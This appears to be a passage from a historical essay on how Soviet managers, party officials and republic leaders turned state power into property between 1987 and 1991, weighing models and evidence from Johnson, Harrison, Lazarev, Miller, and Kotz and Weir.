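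State enterprises could issue non-voting shares from October 1988 and leave their ministries from August 1989. According to EBSCO's reference article on the law, the Soviet parliament allowed private ownership of small factories on 6 March 1990, for the first time since the early 1920s. From August 1990 a unit inside a state firm could register as a "small enterprise" and receive tax breaks.

These measures let managers make more decisions but did not give them the factories. The government left it unclear who owned the results, so several bodies had some claim to almost every firm. Johnson stresses that spontaneous privatization was therefore not usually illegal.

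### The methods

The simplest method exploited the gap between state and market prices. A director sold part of his plant's output at the state price to a cooperative, which might belong to his deputy or his relatives, and the cooperative resold it at the market price. The plant's books showed an ordinary sale. Reason's *Privileged Privatization* called the relationship "parasitic". But some cooperatives inside factories were subcontractors, and others existed so that workers could earn more than the state's wage limits allowed. Workers might give the director part of the goods they made to barter for consumer goods for the whole plant.

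Cooperatives, like the Komsomol's centres, also gave directors access to cash. A state enterprise could pay a cooperative for a service from the enterprise's restricted "non-cash" balance, and the cooperative could then withdraw the money in banknotes.

New banks did the same thing on a larger scale. By 1991 enterprises commonly founded joint-stock banks, which nobody regulated effectively. Enterprises used these banks to get round wage controls and probably to evade taxes. Johnson cites as related evidence the rise in bonuses and "special payments" from 25 per cent of payments to workers in 1980 to 42 per cent in 1990. Banks could also hide a change of owner. Reason described state properties that became joint-stock companies and then set up a bank to buy their holdings, so that outsiders could not easily see which local officials controlled them.

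A lease with a right to buy let tenants buy a plant with the plant's own profits. The price usually depended on book value, which was what the state had paid for the buildings and machines, less depreciation, rather than on what the plant could earn in a market.

A factory manager could form a joint-stock company with the ministry official who supervised him. The manager contributed knowledge of the business, and the official provided political protection. Johnson calls these deals "leveraged quasi-buyouts", always made on very favourable terms and often with no initial cash payment. The shares went mainly to organisations, such as the plant, a bank, a research institute or the ministry, because individual ownership was still politically risky. The manager controlled the shares only while he ran the organisation that held them, so he did not yet have property he could keep after leaving his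 post.

### A worked example

Suppose a plant makes 1,000 tonnes of steel sheet a month, and the plan assigns all of it to other state factories. The state price is 200 roubles a tonne and the market price is 800. The director diverts 100 tonnes to a cooperative that his deputy runs, and the factory that should have received the steel has to buy it from the cooperative.

| Monthly amounts in roubles | All steel sold under the plan | 100 tonnes sold through the cooperative |
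|---|---|---|
| Plant's revenue | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| What the customer pays for the 100 tonnes | 20,000 | 80,000 |
| Cooperative's transport, wages and payments to people who might object | 0 | 20,000 |
| Left for the cooperative's owners | 0 | 40,000 |

The plant's accounts look the same in both columns, so a ministry that checks only revenue will notice nothing. The customer has paid an extra 60,000 roubles, which the cooperative can withdraw in cash.

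Now suppose the same people lease one of the plant's workshops, with a right to buy it at its book value of 480,000 roubles. They can cover the price with a year's profit from reselling the plant's steel, so the state is paid for the workshop with money made from its own steel.

The practice spread because it pushed customers to do the same. Suppose a customer makes ten stoves from each tonne of sheet steel, spends 200 roubles per tonne on other costs and sells the stoves at the state price of 50 roubles each. When steel costs 200 roubles a tonne, the customer earns 500 − 200 − 200 = 100 roubles per tonne. When steel costs 800, it loses 500 roubles per tonne and would have to charge 100 roubles a stove to break even. Its director must therefore also sell outside the plan, even if he has no wish to enrich himself.

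The economist Sergei Guriev argues in *Gorbachev vs. Deng* that a system with both planned and free prices works only if managers are confident that the government will make suppliers deliver their quotas at the planned price. Once managers doubt this, they expect to buy their materials at market prices, so they must sell their own output at market prices to afford them. Each manager acts on what he expects others to do, as in an organisational bank run, but he may be trying to keep his factory open rather than seize it.

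### What managers were trying to do

Johnson continued this research with the economist Heidi Kroll, and they published *Managerial Strategies for Spontaneous Privatization* later in 1991. The questionnaire he drew up that June for interviews with managers in Ukraine had separate questions about a firm's legal form, its contracts and who actually controlled it. Managers were to say who owned the firm's shares and whether anyone could sell them, whether the head of any attached cooperative had previously worked at the plant, which agency had authority over the firm in 1985, and whether they still took orders from it. Legal form alone was a poor guide to control, since a plant could become a joint-stock company and still obey its ministry, or remain a state enterprise on paper while its director did as he pleased.

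In his June paper, he doesn't say how many firms he based his conclusions on, and he calls the evidence limited. It is still useful because he collected it before anyone knew how the Soviet Union would end.

Johnson found that managers took the initiative in most cases, often with a clear idea of what they wanted to do with their independence. But a manager usually needed an alliance with his immediate superiors in the ministry, because together they had the information needed to control the plant. These two groups were therefore likely to gain, while higher officials stood to lose unless they could create new bodies to head, such as holding companies. Johnson was unsure how full-time party officials would do, though he thought regional party secretaries would benefit from their long involvement in industry.

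Much of what the managers did was a response to the failure of the state supply system. They could not enforce contracts in court, money was losing its value, and conflicts between the republics were disrupting deliveries. Some managers therefore combined all stages of production in one joint-stock company, preferably within a single republic, where they could watch one another. Others made long-term arrangements with collective farms to feed their workers. New private firms often gave a state enterprise a stake in return for premises, supplies and political protection. McDonald's in Moscow had its own supply chain but lacked such a network. After its early success, suppliers raised their prices and various levels of government tried to go back on their agreements.

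In Latvia and Estonia, a few firms with mostly Russian employees changed their legal form because the employees did not want the republic's government to supervise them. Supplies and profit had little to do with these changes.

A leased plant or new holding company does not by itself show that a manager was abandoning the regime for property. Johnson thought that the growth of market dealings and the collapse of state supply had made managers want new contracts, which then made them want ownership. He also wrote that there was "definitely an element of theft", since people often obtained control of assets without paying for them. The same director could be adapting to the collapse of state supply and stealing.

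Johnson thought the political effect was already serious. The party had relied on the self-interest of people who wanted to rise within it, but now ambitious officials did best by promoting a new enterprise and getting an implicit share in it. He concluded that the nomenklatura was breaking apart, probably beyond repair. This is strong evidence that officials began to look after themselves before the state fell. It is weaker evidence of how much of industry they had taken. Probably only several thousand enterprises had left their ministries in this way, while Russia alone had nearly 24,000 medium-sized and large industrial enterprises at the start of 1991. Most directors had more control over their plants' income by then, but the state still owned the plants.

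### The gas ministry becomes Gazprom

Some higher officials avoided losing out by turning their ministries into companies. These large corporate groups, each formed from a ministry or one of its departments, were called *concerns*, a new word in Russian that Solnick traces to English.

The gas industry was among the first to change. In August 1989 the gas ministry's enterprises became a state concern called Gazprom, and Viktor Chernomyrdin, who had been minister since 1985, became its chairman. He gave up a seat in the government to run an organisation that held the gas fields and the trunk pipelines. The state still owned everything, but Chernomyrdin now headed a business that had its own revenue and could outlast the government that created it.

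When the Soviet Union broke up, Gazprom lost its assets in the other republics but kept those in Russia. Chernomyrdin joined Yeltsin's government in May 1992 and became prime minister that December. His deputy, Rem Vyakhirev, succeeded him as head of Gazprom. A presidential decree of November 1992 turned Gazprom into a joint-stock company under special rules, which kept it whole while the government privatized most other industries plant by plant. The state kept about 40 per cent of the shares and sold the rest, mostly in 1994. For several years it let Gazprom's managers vote most of its stake.

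The oil ministry, by contrast, became a joint-stock company only in the autumn of 1991, and it soon split into several rival companies run by former heads of its regional production units.

Physical differences between oil and gas probably explain part of the contrast. An oil producer could ship its product by train or sea, but a gas field was worth little without the pipeline to its customers, so the head of a single field had little to gain by breaking away. Gazprom shows that officials could secure an organisation's assets without splitting it up. Its leaders acted before their subordinates could, and kept the hierarchy that let them command the whole industry. But they didn't become Gazprom's outright owners, and Chernomyrdin, as chairman, still depended on the state for his position.

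### How the 1992 programme confirmed insider control

Yeltsin's ministers therefore inherited an industry that the state owned but its managers largely controlled. The political scientist Leon Aron writes in *Structure and Context in the Study of Post-Soviet Russia* that the *red directors*, the Soviet-era managers of large state enterprises, kept their positions when communism ended.

*Elites in Transition* (Aervitz, 2005) describes how the 1992 privatization programme worked. A large enterprise first became a joint-stock company in which the government held all the shares. Its board included the general manager, who had two votes, and representatives of the workers, the federal government and the local government, who had one each. Management also assessed the company's value, even though managers who hoped to buy shares had good reason to set it low.

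The employees, usually following their director's lead, then chose one of three packages. One gave them a quarter of the shares free, but without votes. Most firms preferred the package that let managers and workers buy 51 per cent of the voting shares at 1.7 times the book value of July 1992. The price was low because inflation was so high. If a plant had a book value of 10 million roubles, its insiders could buy 51 per cent for 8.67 million. If prices had since risen fivefold, the same share of its buildings and machines would be worth 25.5 million, so the insiders would be paying about a third of what their stake was worth.

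Russian policymakers had not set out to favour insiders to this extent. Solnick describes the wider opportunities for management buyouts as concessions. McFaul (1995) writes in *State Power, Institutional Change, and the Politics of Privatization in Russia* that within a year, by the summer of 1993, insiders held majority stakes in two-thirds of the firms that the state had privatized or was privatizing. Few of these firms had changed how they operated, and state subsidies amounted to 22 per cent of Russia's national product.

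When insiders held a majority of a company's shares, most of those shares at first belonged to workers. In 16 interviews in 2004, Aervitz asked business people and officials in Veliky Novgorod how directors had come to own so many of them. Workers with a handful of shares went to their first shareholders' meeting and found they could not affect any decision. Many were not receiving their wages and needed money, so they sold. Directors encouraged them to sell to the management and warned that an outside owner would close the plant. One interviewee knew a director who had gathered about 85 per cent of the shares, probably through people acting on his behalf.

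This happened mainly in food processing and timber. The city's large fertiliser plant went to an outsider who had sat on the local commission that valued it. The electronics plants, which mainly supplied the armed forces, had employed about 50,000 people in a city of roughly 280,000. About 90 per cent of demand for their products came from the state. When the orders stopped, the plants had outdated equipment and nothing that anyone wanted to buy, and their directors hesitated to become owners. Interviews about events a decade earlier in a single city are thin evidence, but they suggest that factory directors had very different incentives to leave state ownership. The director of a meat factory could expect to gain a business, while a defence manager stood to lose his only large customer.

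### Did the command system fail first?

According to the property argument, the loss of control over officials helped cause the collapse. In *Are Command Economies Unstable?* (2003), the economic historian Mark Harrison argues instead that officials seized assets because the command system had already failed.

His model has two actors, a dictator and a producer. The producer decides how hard to work. He works hard only if someone checks his output, and if the reward for success and the penalty for failure together outweigh the cost of the effort. The dictator decides whether to check. If he stops, the producer steals part of the output and also makes less of it. Write M for the cost of monitoring, W for the rewards the dictator must pay, S for the output that producers would steal and L for the output he would lose because they worked less. He goes on monitoring as long as

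M + W < S + L.

Such a system can fail suddenly. Suppose S = 10, L = 30 and W = 15. If monitoring costs 20, the dictator spends 35 to protect 40 and continues. If the cost rises to 26, he spends 41 to protect 40, so he does better by giving up. Output then falls by 30, although monitoring costs rose by only 6.

This fits the record of Soviet output per head, which rose fivefold between 1928 and 1987. Growth slowed badly after the mid-1970s but did not stop. Then, between 1989 and 1992, output per head fell by about 40 per cent. Steady decay does not easily explain such a sharp turn.

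Punishment matters in the model because the dictator spends almost nothing on a threat that works but has to pay out every reward that works. A government that can no longer threaten people must spend more on rewards. According to Harrison, stricter discipline between 1983 and 1986 probably did make people work harder, but under Gorbachev heavier penalties ran into social and political limits. When coal miners went on strike in the summer of 1989, the government raised their wages. Harrison thinks the leadership learned from the strikes that the effort it could get from people was no longer worth the expense, so it stopped trying to enforce its commands. Officials took this as their signal to convert power into property. He accepts that these officials were critically important in tearing the state apart once the collapse was under way, but denies that they explain why it began.

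His evidence that monitoring had become more expensive is weak, as he partly acknowledges. The share of public-sector employees working in administration stayed at about 2 per cent for decades. As a proxy for the less visible costs, he uses the share of the working population in the Communist Party, which rose from 3 per cent in 1940 to 11 per cent in 1973 and 15 per cent in 1986. But most members had ordinary jobs, and many joined to advance their careers. A slow rise over half a century also does little to explain why the leadership gave up in 1989.

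The dates are a further difficulty because officials were taking assets before the miners' strikes and before output fell. Komsomol centres were turning enterprise money into cash in 1987, and by 1988 there were cooperatives inside factories and the first leases. Officials could do this without seeing the command system collapse, but they needed permission, so Harrison is right to look first at what the leadership decided.

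The model also cannot show whether officials' disloyalty helped cause the failure, because Harrison combines the dictator and his agents into one actor and assumes that nobody gains from giving up office. In Johnson's account, a manager usually needed the help of his immediate superior in the ministry, who was one of the people supposed to be monitoring him. An official with an interest in a company had no reason to report it, so Moscow would have had to send someone else to find out what was happening at the plant. This could be why the cost of monitoring rose from 20 to 26 in the numerical example. The seizure of assets may therefore have both resulted from weak control and helped make control too expensive.

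### Were the industrial lobbies defending the old system?

The historian Chris Miller argues in *The Struggle to Save the Soviet Economy*, which draws on archives and interviews with Gorbachev's advisers, that the most powerful managers blocked market reform. This is a more direct challenge to the idea that managers wanted to become owners, since one would expect aspiring owners to support reform.

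In his review of Miller's book, Guriev writes that Miller identifies the three great lobbies as defence, energy and agriculture. Defence, the largest, produced about a fifth of Soviet industrial output, used 60 per cent of the country's steel and employed some 15 million people. Gorbachev understood how China had reformed its economy and tried to do something similar in industry and farming, but he could neither defeat these lobbies nor afford to buy them off. He and the head of the state planning committee once agreed that they would lose their jobs if they cut the military budget.

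Keeping the lobbies content helped push the budget deficit from about 2 per cent of GDP in 1985 to 10 per cent in 1990 and more than 30 per cent in 1991, although scholars dispute the exact figures. Lower income from foreign trade after oil prices fell accounted for about 2 percentage points of the increase, and Gorbachev's anti-alcohol campaign accounted for about 1. Most of the rest came from military spending, public investment and lower taxes on enterprise profits.

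Guriev finds the overall argument convincing but sees gaps in it. Miller supports his choice of these three lobbies with only one essay by a reform economist, which names them without explaining why. He gives figures for the size of the defence industry but not for the other two. He also leaves out the central party apparatus, which resisted Gorbachev because he threatened its power, and the leaders of the republics, who had interests of their own. Guriev adds that the leadership's poor grasp of economics may have done as much damage as any lobby. Even willing managers could not have followed a mixed system of planned and free prices once they stopped believing the government would enforce it.

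Miller's evidence is also easier to reconcile with the property argument than it first appears, because a manager who lobbied to keep state prices was not necessarily loyal to the state. The lobbies fought for cheap materials and higher prices for their own products. In the steel example, the cooperative's profit depends on the plan. If the government had freed all prices, the plant would have had to pay the market price for its ore and coal, and could have sold its sheet openly for 800 roubles, leaving nothing for a cooperative to earn by reselling it. A director who profited from the gap between state and market prices would oppose both the old controls and a full market. The political scientist Joel Hellman later similarly argued that in post-communist countries, the early winners from partial reforms tried to block further reform.

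The lower taxes on profits can likewise be interpreted as a concession to industrial managers who wanted the existing system to continue on better terms. They also left enterprises with more money that managers could move into cooperatives, banks and leases.

This doesn't refute Miller's argument, because not every manager had something to sell. Energy was one of his three lobbies, but the gas industry had a product that foreigners would pay for, and it left its ministry two years before the Soviet Union ended. The defence industry depended on the state as its buyer, and the old system was still the best option for many of its managers. According to Guriev, the August 1991 coup came from the interests that Miller names.

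## The Communist Party: blocked careers and hidden funds

A factory director could take over his factory, but most people who worked for the Communist Party of the Soviet Union (CPSU) controlled nothing they could sell. The secretary of a party cell in a workshop ran meetings, collected dues and watched his colleagues, usually on an ordinary worker's pay. Lazarev argues that such people worked in exchange for the promise of better posts later. By the 1980s, the party was no longer keeping that promise.

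### Loyalty as deferred pay

Lazarev divides the party's active people into bosses, who hold well-paid posts, and activists, who hope to get one. An activist earns an ordinary wage w and gives the party extra work or dues worth d a year. After t years he receives a post that pays b, and he holds it until he retires, T years after joining. If he had never joined he would have earned w throughout, so joining pays if

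(w − d)t + b(T − t) > wT.

Write B for b − w, the amount by which the post pays more than an ordinary job. Taking wT from both sides leaves B(T − t) − dt > 0, and dividing by Bt gives

d/B < T/t − 1.

Suppose T is 40 years. If the activist must wait 10 years, he serves for those 10 and collects benefits for the other 30, so he will accept service worth up to 3B a year. If he must wait 25 years, he collects for only 15 and will accept no more than 0.6B a year. Most people value distant income less than income today, so the last column of the table discounts future income at 5 per cent a year.

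| Wait for a post | Years in the post | Most service he will give each year | The same, with discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 30 | 3B | 1.2B |
| 15 years | 25 | 1.7B | 0.6B |
| 20 years | 20 | B | 0.4B |
| 25 years | 15 | 0.6B | 0.2B |

For the bosses this worked like a loan, because they received the service at once and the party paid for it years later.

### Why the wait grew

The party could reward activists for their service with posts only if old officials left. A boss who stayed another year kept his premium, but he discouraged the activists waiting for promotion, which hurt the party as a whole. Lazarev concludes that officials would break the bargain by staying unless a dictator forced them out. He interprets the Great Terror of 1937 and 1938 as largely a forced retirement, which opened posts to people who had served for about a decade. As evidence, he notes that local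 party budgets almost doubled as the terror ended, which he takes to be overdue pay. But most of the terror's victims were ordinary people with no post to vacate, so his interpretation can explain at most what happened inside the party.

Officials became much safer after Stalin's death, and safer still after Leonid Brezhnev replaced Nikita Khrushchev in 1964. *Promotion Contracts and Support for the Soviet Regime* (Lazarev 2003) estimates that under Stalin officials could rarely expect more than twenty years in office. By the early 1980s top officials could expect about forty, and men who had won their first important posts in the late 1930s and 1940s were still in charge.

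A small example shows how this affected people lower down. Suppose 50 activists are waiting for 100 posts. If officials hold their posts for 20 years, five posts open each year and a newcomer waits 10 years. If they stay for 40 years, he waits 20. Longer tenure also makes a post worth more to whoever gets it. But even if officials retired at year 50 instead of year 40, a 25-year wait would justify service of only B a year, a third of what the 10-year wait did.

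The party could also create new posts for people who had waited long enough. It then needed more activists to support the extra bosses, and these activists expected posts too. Lazarev calls this the "Ponzi Party", after the fraud that pays early investors with later investors' money. Membership grew from 6 million in the late 1940s to nearly 19 million by 1989, about a tenth of all adults. A Hoover Institution article on the party's financial archives suggests a simpler motive for the growth, since every new member paid dues.

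The model better explains why young people might stop joining the party than why long-serving activists would turn against it. Someone who has waited 20 years cannot recover those years, and if he expects a post in five more, he still gains by staying. Lazarev accepts this, but he assumes that people who feel cheated will demand justice even when they would gain more by keeping quiet, an assumption about psychology that is not part of the inequality.

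### Forced retirements and elections

Yuri Andropov, who led the party from 1982 to 1984, began to retire senior officials again, and Gorbachev went much further. In March 1988 he told the Politburo about construction officials who had refused to build a road that a settlement of retired railway workers needed for its gas supply. "It is necessary to break up these nomenklaturshchiki," he said (quoted in Hahn, *Perestroika's Demise*). The removals mainly helped deputies and second secretaries in their forties and fifties, many of whom had been stuck for ten years or more. Lower-level activists saw little change in their chances of promotion.

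Lazarev exaggerates in saying that by the end of the 1980s the turnover must have looked "scarily similar" to the Great Terror from inside the elite. Gorbachev's officials lost their jobs but not their lives, and some soon found other party work. Hahn describes how the party's staff dragged out a reorganisation of the Central Committee's departments, due by the end of 1988, for a year or more. By the time it was over, the new Russian Communist Party had its own departments, which employed 275 former Central Committee staff.

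Elections were a more serious threat, because officials could not always arrange the result. In March 1989 Leningrad's voters rejected the regional party leader, Yuri Solovyov, as a deputy to the new Soviet parliament, although he was the only candidate on the ballot. He lost his party post that summer. Unlike a Komsomol official, who faced an age limit, a party official had expected to stay. If an official with ten years left before retirement now has a one-in-five chance of losing his post at the start of each year, he can expect about 3.6 more years of the premium instead of ten. His exit incentive has risen, even though nobody has offered him any property.

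Meanwhile the reforms gave activists other ways to earn. An ambitious engineer could join a cooperative, or earn more at a state enterprise once the government lifted its limits on salaries. In the inequality, a higher w means a smaller B. If the premium halves, an activist facing the same wait will give half as much service.

As activists drifted away, the bosses had less reason to keep their side of the bargain. In the 2003 version of the model, a boss chooses between a lucrative post that he must eventually give up and property that pays less each year but lasts. Suppose the activists' help makes his post worth 15 a year and he has 12 years left, for a total of 180. Property would bring him and his heirs 5 a year for 30 years, or 150, so he keeps his post. If the activists leave and the post is worth only 10 a year, the total falls to 120 and he gains more by taking the property. Lazarev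 adds that the end of the Cold War had just opened new sources of income in foreign trade and credit, which officials could draw on without the activists' help.

### Privatization as a bankruptcy settlement

Lazarev describes privatization as the party's declaration of bankruptcy, followed by an auction of all elite positions. People who had waited years for a post could now compete for property instead, and in his view the losers "had no reasonable ground to complain".

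The comparison with bankruptcy fails in one respect. A bankrupt firm's creditors are supposed to come before its owners, but here the bosses, who were the debtors, had the advantage at the auction. The 1992 privatization rules favoured people who worked in the enterprise and gave no credit for years of party service. Factory managers, whom Lazarev's 2001 paper includes among the activists, did well under these rules, but a district party instructor who had spent fifteen years writing reports got no repayment. Privatization may have satisfied the disappointed people who were best placed to cause trouble, but it left most of what the party owed its activists unpaid.

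### What Lazarev tested

The argument depends on waiting times, but Lazarev admits in the 2003 paper that no systematic data exist on how long officials stayed in their posts. He published a version of that paper as *Economics of One-Party State* (2005).

*Political labor market, government policy, and stability of a non-democratic regime* (Lazarev, 2007) reports the statistical test, which concerned a different part of the model. Lazarev used figures on the number of party candidates (new recruits on probation for about a year) in nine Soviet republics between 1956 and 1968. If people joined in the hope of a better post, recruitment should rise with the number of party posts and with officials' pay, and fall when ordinary people live better.

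The results mostly had the expected signs. Recruitment rose with the number of posts and fell as retail sales grew, which suggests that people were more willing to join when ordinary life was poor. Officials' salaries had a positive effect, but it was too weak to distinguish from chance. Lazarev attributes this to outsiders being unable to see what officials earned. He may be right, but activists who did not know the salaries could not have made the model's calculation very exactly.

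The evidence has other limits. The nine republics were all fairly small and did not include Russia or Ukraine. Lazarev had party salaries by republic for only three years, one of them before the period he studied, and estimated the rest from the number of party committees. The party decided how many candidates to admit, so the figures do not simply measure how many people wanted to join. The data stop 17 years before Gorbachev took power.

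The choice of candidates creates a larger problem. Paid party officials made up only about 1 per cent of the membership. When promotion is uncertain, the right-hand side of the inequality must be multiplied by the chance of getting a post. With a chance of 1 in 100 and a wait of 10 years, an activist should give no more than 0.03B a year. Membership also opened the way to management jobs, which improved the odds, but the prospect of a boss's post can't have been much of an incentive for a typical recruit. The 2001 paper avoided this problem by counting only people already in junior nomenklatura posts as activists. Those people had a real prospect of promotion, and the test does not cover them.

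Lazarev's long-run figures also fit his argument badly in the Gorbachev years, which matter most. His index of the expected reward for joining the party, based on administrators' relative pay and the number of administrative jobs per member, rose while the number of candidates fell. He suggests that delayed retirements outweighed the better rewards, but this is hard to reconcile with his own account of officials being forced out faster. A simpler explanation is that fewer people expected the party to last. That is closer to Solnick's bank run than to the idea that the wait for promotion had grown too long.

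### What the party did with its money

The party was also running short of cash. Its income came mainly from dues and the profits of its newspapers and books. The Central Committee's treasurer told regional officials in 1948 that they would have to support themselves this way, according to the Hoover Institution article, and by the mid-1960s the party was putting its surpluses into an emergency fund outside the budget. Between 1989 and the summer of 1991, membership fell from about 19 million to about 15 million, and the party lost the dues of those who left.

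*Minutes Of Meeting No. 2 of the Politburo of the Central Committee* records that the leadership discussed the party's problems in the move to a market economy on 20 September 1990. The fullest public account of what followed is the transcript of a Russian parliamentary hearing in February 1992, published as *Supreme Soviet Investigation of the 1991 Coup*. Yevgeny Lisov, Russia's deputy prosecutor general, testified that Gorbachev had signed a resolution on 11 July 1991 that let the party's business department found cooperatives and joint ventures and put money in banks.

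Lisov's investigators had traced about 7 billion roubles of party property, including 2.5 billion in real estate, and had frozen the accounts they found. The parliamentary commission listed 1 billion roubles at Avtobank, 500 million each at Unikombank and a trade union bank, and 150 million at Tokobank. The business department had also given 700 million to the party committee in the armed forces, a month or two before the August coup. Alexei Surkov, a member of the commission, said about 40 million of that was left in the committee's account. The rest had gone to about a dozen organisations, and Surkov believed the money's only purpose was to set up businesses.

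Nikolai Kruchina had run the business department since 1983. When he presented the party's budget to its congress in 1990, reformists complained that it hid many assets, according to Deseret News' *The Central Committee Chief of Administration Kills Himself*. About six weeks before the coup he told a newspaper that the party had no part in any commercial firm. The commission's evidence of party banks and companies founded in 1990 and 1991 contradicts him. Kruchina died on 26 August 1991, five days after the coup failed. The KGB said he had jumped from the window of his seventh-floor flat and left a note, but did not reveal its contents, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Who’s Out in Soviet Union?*. Lisov's team got its first information about the party's finances from the inquiry into his death.

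These findings show the party trying to protect its funds, much as the Komsomol's leaders had done, but they do not show that party officials became the owners. The bankers and managers who held the money may have gained more. Someone at the hearing asked in writing about new firms that admitted receiving party money but refused to return it, and Lisov replied that his team had not worked on collecting it. Inflation also helped the banks, because a bank that had taken a billion roubles from the party still owed only a billion after prices more than tripled in January 1992.

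### The missing billions

Journalists and politicians were by then looking for far larger sums. Surkov repeated an estimate from *Forbes* magazine that the party had moved at least 60 tonnes of gold abroad and kept between 15 and 50 billion dollars in Western banks. Lisov told the same hearing that he had no convincing evidence of gold leaving the country. When Surkov asked about a story that Gorbachev had tried to fly billions of roubles abroad in his plane, Lisov called it a rumour. Lisov's team had found 26 million dollars in hard currency.

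Investigators did document that the Politburo sent between 200 and 250 million dollars to foreign communist parties and movements over ten years, most of it from the state budget. KGB couriers delivered the cash and brought back signed receipts. The French party received the most, 24 million dollars. The payments stopped in mid-1990. The Politburo was spending public money without any public authority, but it was buying influence abroad, so the payments are not evidence that Soviet officials enriched themselves.

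Much of the talk of missing gold came from comparing Western estimates with Soviet figures, though the two were not comparable. Time's *Desperately Seeking Rubles* reported Western estimates of 2,500 to 3,500 tons in the Soviet reserve when perestroika began. A former prime minister put the reserve at 784 tons in January 1990, and Gorbachev's adviser Grigori Yavlinsky said in September 1991 that only 240 were left, because the country had sold two-thirds of its gold abroad in 1990. The two Soviet figures roughly agree, since selling two-thirds of 784 tons would leave about 260. The gap between the Western estimates and 784 tons may reflect earlier sales, or the estimates may have been too high. Party leaders did have a say in such sales. The Moscow Times' *Party Kept Governing Court Told* reported that one document in the later court case on the party indicated that Gorbachev, as head of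 the Politburo, had approved a government sale of gold and diamonds, though his approval does not show that party leaders kept the proceeds.

*Time* also saw reason to doubt the party's denials in the death of Kruchina and that of his predecessor, Georgi Pavlov, who fell from a window six weeks later. The deaths are suspicious, but they don't show where any money went. In the introduction to the hearing transcript, the editor asserts that the party laundered billions but concedes that the investigators had documents for only a few million.

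Their failure to find more is weak evidence that there was no more to find. Lisov said that foreign authorities would not open bank records until he named a suspect, which he could not do without the records. Two of his investigators had just gone home because their daily allowance was 25 roubles and a hotel room cost 100. The party's archives do not settle the question either. The Hoover Institution article says that the emergency fund helped start the fortunes of many "new Russian" families, but it traces none of them, and it acknowledges that the party's budgets do not show what its bosses had accumulated by 1991. Solnick points out that the known documents concern the Central Committee's own funds, and that we may never learn what happened to the regional committees' assets.

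## The break-up of 1990 and 1991: which leaders abandoned the Soviet state, and why

While the Communist Party's treasurers were moving its money into banks, the leaders of the Soviet republics were claiming mines, oilfields and factories. In December 1991 three of those leaders declared that the Soviet Union no longer existed, and hardly anyone in high office tried to stop them.

Officials were abandoning both a state-owned economy and a union of fifteen republics, but an official could want to end one and keep the other. A director who hoped to own his factory had good reason to keep his suppliers in Ukraine and his customers in Kazakhstan inside one country. A republic's president could want independence and still intend to keep industry state-owned. An explanation based on property therefore has to account for the break-up of the union as well as the turn to capitalism.

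### The case that the elite chose capitalism

Kotz and Weir interviewed more than fifty people, including former government and party leaders, policy advisers, trade unionists and new businessmen. They argue that three groups competed for power once Gorbachev allowed open debate. Gorbachev's group wanted democratic socialism, an old guard wanted to keep the existing system with small changes, and a coalition around Yeltsin wanted capitalism. The reforms had weakened the top leadership's hold over ministers, managers and party secretaries, so these officials could decide the contest by choosing whom to support.

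In this account, most officials compared what each programme offered them. Democratic socialism would have exposed them to elections and cut their privileges, and the old system had been performing badly since the mid-1970s. Capitalism gave them a way to keep what they had and add to it. Ideology did little to hold them back, because few still took it seriously and officials had followed sharp changes in the party line since Stalin's day.

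Kotz and Weir instead attribute the end of the union to Yeltsin's ambition. In a later statement in the Institute for Public Accuracy's *Gorbachev's Contested Legacy*, Kotz said that Yeltsin took the state apart and that it did not collapse. Yeltsin did this, in Kotz's account, because he could gain full power only by separating Russia from the rest of the union. The officials who wanted property supported him, and he used their support to break up the country.

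The interviews have the same weakness as memoirs, because the people interviewed already knew how events had turned out. The sociologist Simon Clarke, who reviewed the book, made the more basic complaint that Kotz and Weir never define the elite or analyse its structure, so nobody can check whether most of it did what they say. Another review, *Revolution From Above* (2008), notes that they estimate the elite's size at about 100,000, but that figure is of little use without a list of the posts it covers.

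Clarke also thought they had identified the wrong people. Most of the first capitalists and leaders of the democratic movement had a party or Komsomol background, but few had belonged to the elite. They were mainly younger people who could not rise because old men would not retire. Even Yeltsin went into opposition only after he had lost his place at the top. On this view, the people who abandoned the system were those it had failed to promote, which broadly fits Lazarev's model of unpaid activists.

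Clarke is right about the Komsomol's entrepreneurs, but he overlooks how far the practice had spread by 1991. The historian Stephen Cohen, in *Soviet Fates and Lost Alternatives*, writes that by then ministers were typically turning their industries into businesses, bankers were doing the same with their capital, and even high-ranking officers were privatizing military assets. Ministers belong to the elite on any definition, but their actions in 1991 do not prove that they had wanted capitalism in 1988. Clarke instead argues that elites want to stay on top, and that the Soviet elite did so by adjusting to each turn in policy and trying to anticipate the next.

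### A survey of 73 Muscovites

Kotz and Weir rely on a 1994 study of Moscow elites by the political scientist Judith Kullberg to show what officials wanted before the outcome was known. The researchers held focus groups with 73 people in 1991 and classified them by the views they expressed. More than three-quarters leaned towards capitalism. Clarke objects that only two-thirds had ever been in the party and that none held a senior position.

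His first point is weaker than it seems. Two-thirds of the 73, or about 49 people, were past or present party members, which leaves 24 who had never joined. More than three-quarters, or at least 55, favoured capitalism. Even if all 24 non-members were in that group, it also included at least 31 of the 49 past or present members, or 63 per cent. But his second point is sound, because 49 Muscovites without senior posts are a poor guide to the views of ministers, generals and the party secretaries who ran the provinces.

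*Liberal Elites, Socialist Masses, and Problems of Russian Democracy* (Kullberg and Zimmerman 1999) reports larger surveys, which put matching questions to Moscow elites and the Russian public in 1992–93 and 1995. Respondents rated their agreement with statements about politics and the economy, and the researchers averaged the answers on two scales from −2 to 2. They counted anyone above zero on both scales as a liberal democrat, so the label covers mild sympathizers as well as committed believers. The share of elite respondents in this group was similar to that in the 1991 study, and the gap between elite and public was considerable.

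Kullberg and Zimmerman attribute the gap largely to economic opportunity. People who could expect to do well under the new arrangements favoured them. This explanation supports the property argument in a general way. By 1993, however, respondents could see who was gaining, and they may have changed their views to suit their prospects.

They also found that the overwhelming majority of the elite, like the public, still wanted the state to own all heavy industry. This is hard to reconcile with Kotz and Weir's argument, because people who had turned to capitalism in order to own steelworks and oilfields should have answered differently. Some may have hidden their hopes of ownership. Others probably took capitalism to mean full shops and competitive elections, which an official could want without expecting to own anything.

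PONARS's *How the Soviet Elite Lost Faith in Socialism in the 1980s* (2014), a commentary for a network of scholars who study the region, illustrates this second attitude with an invented story. A Russian compares himself with Gonzales, a well-off man in Honduras, and sees that he will never live as well, although his own country is far more advanced. He asks why he should put up with growing hardship for noble goals, and decides that under capitalism he would be far better off than Gonzales. The story describes a motive that people with no factory to take could have shared, though it is not evidence that they did.

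### What the public wanted

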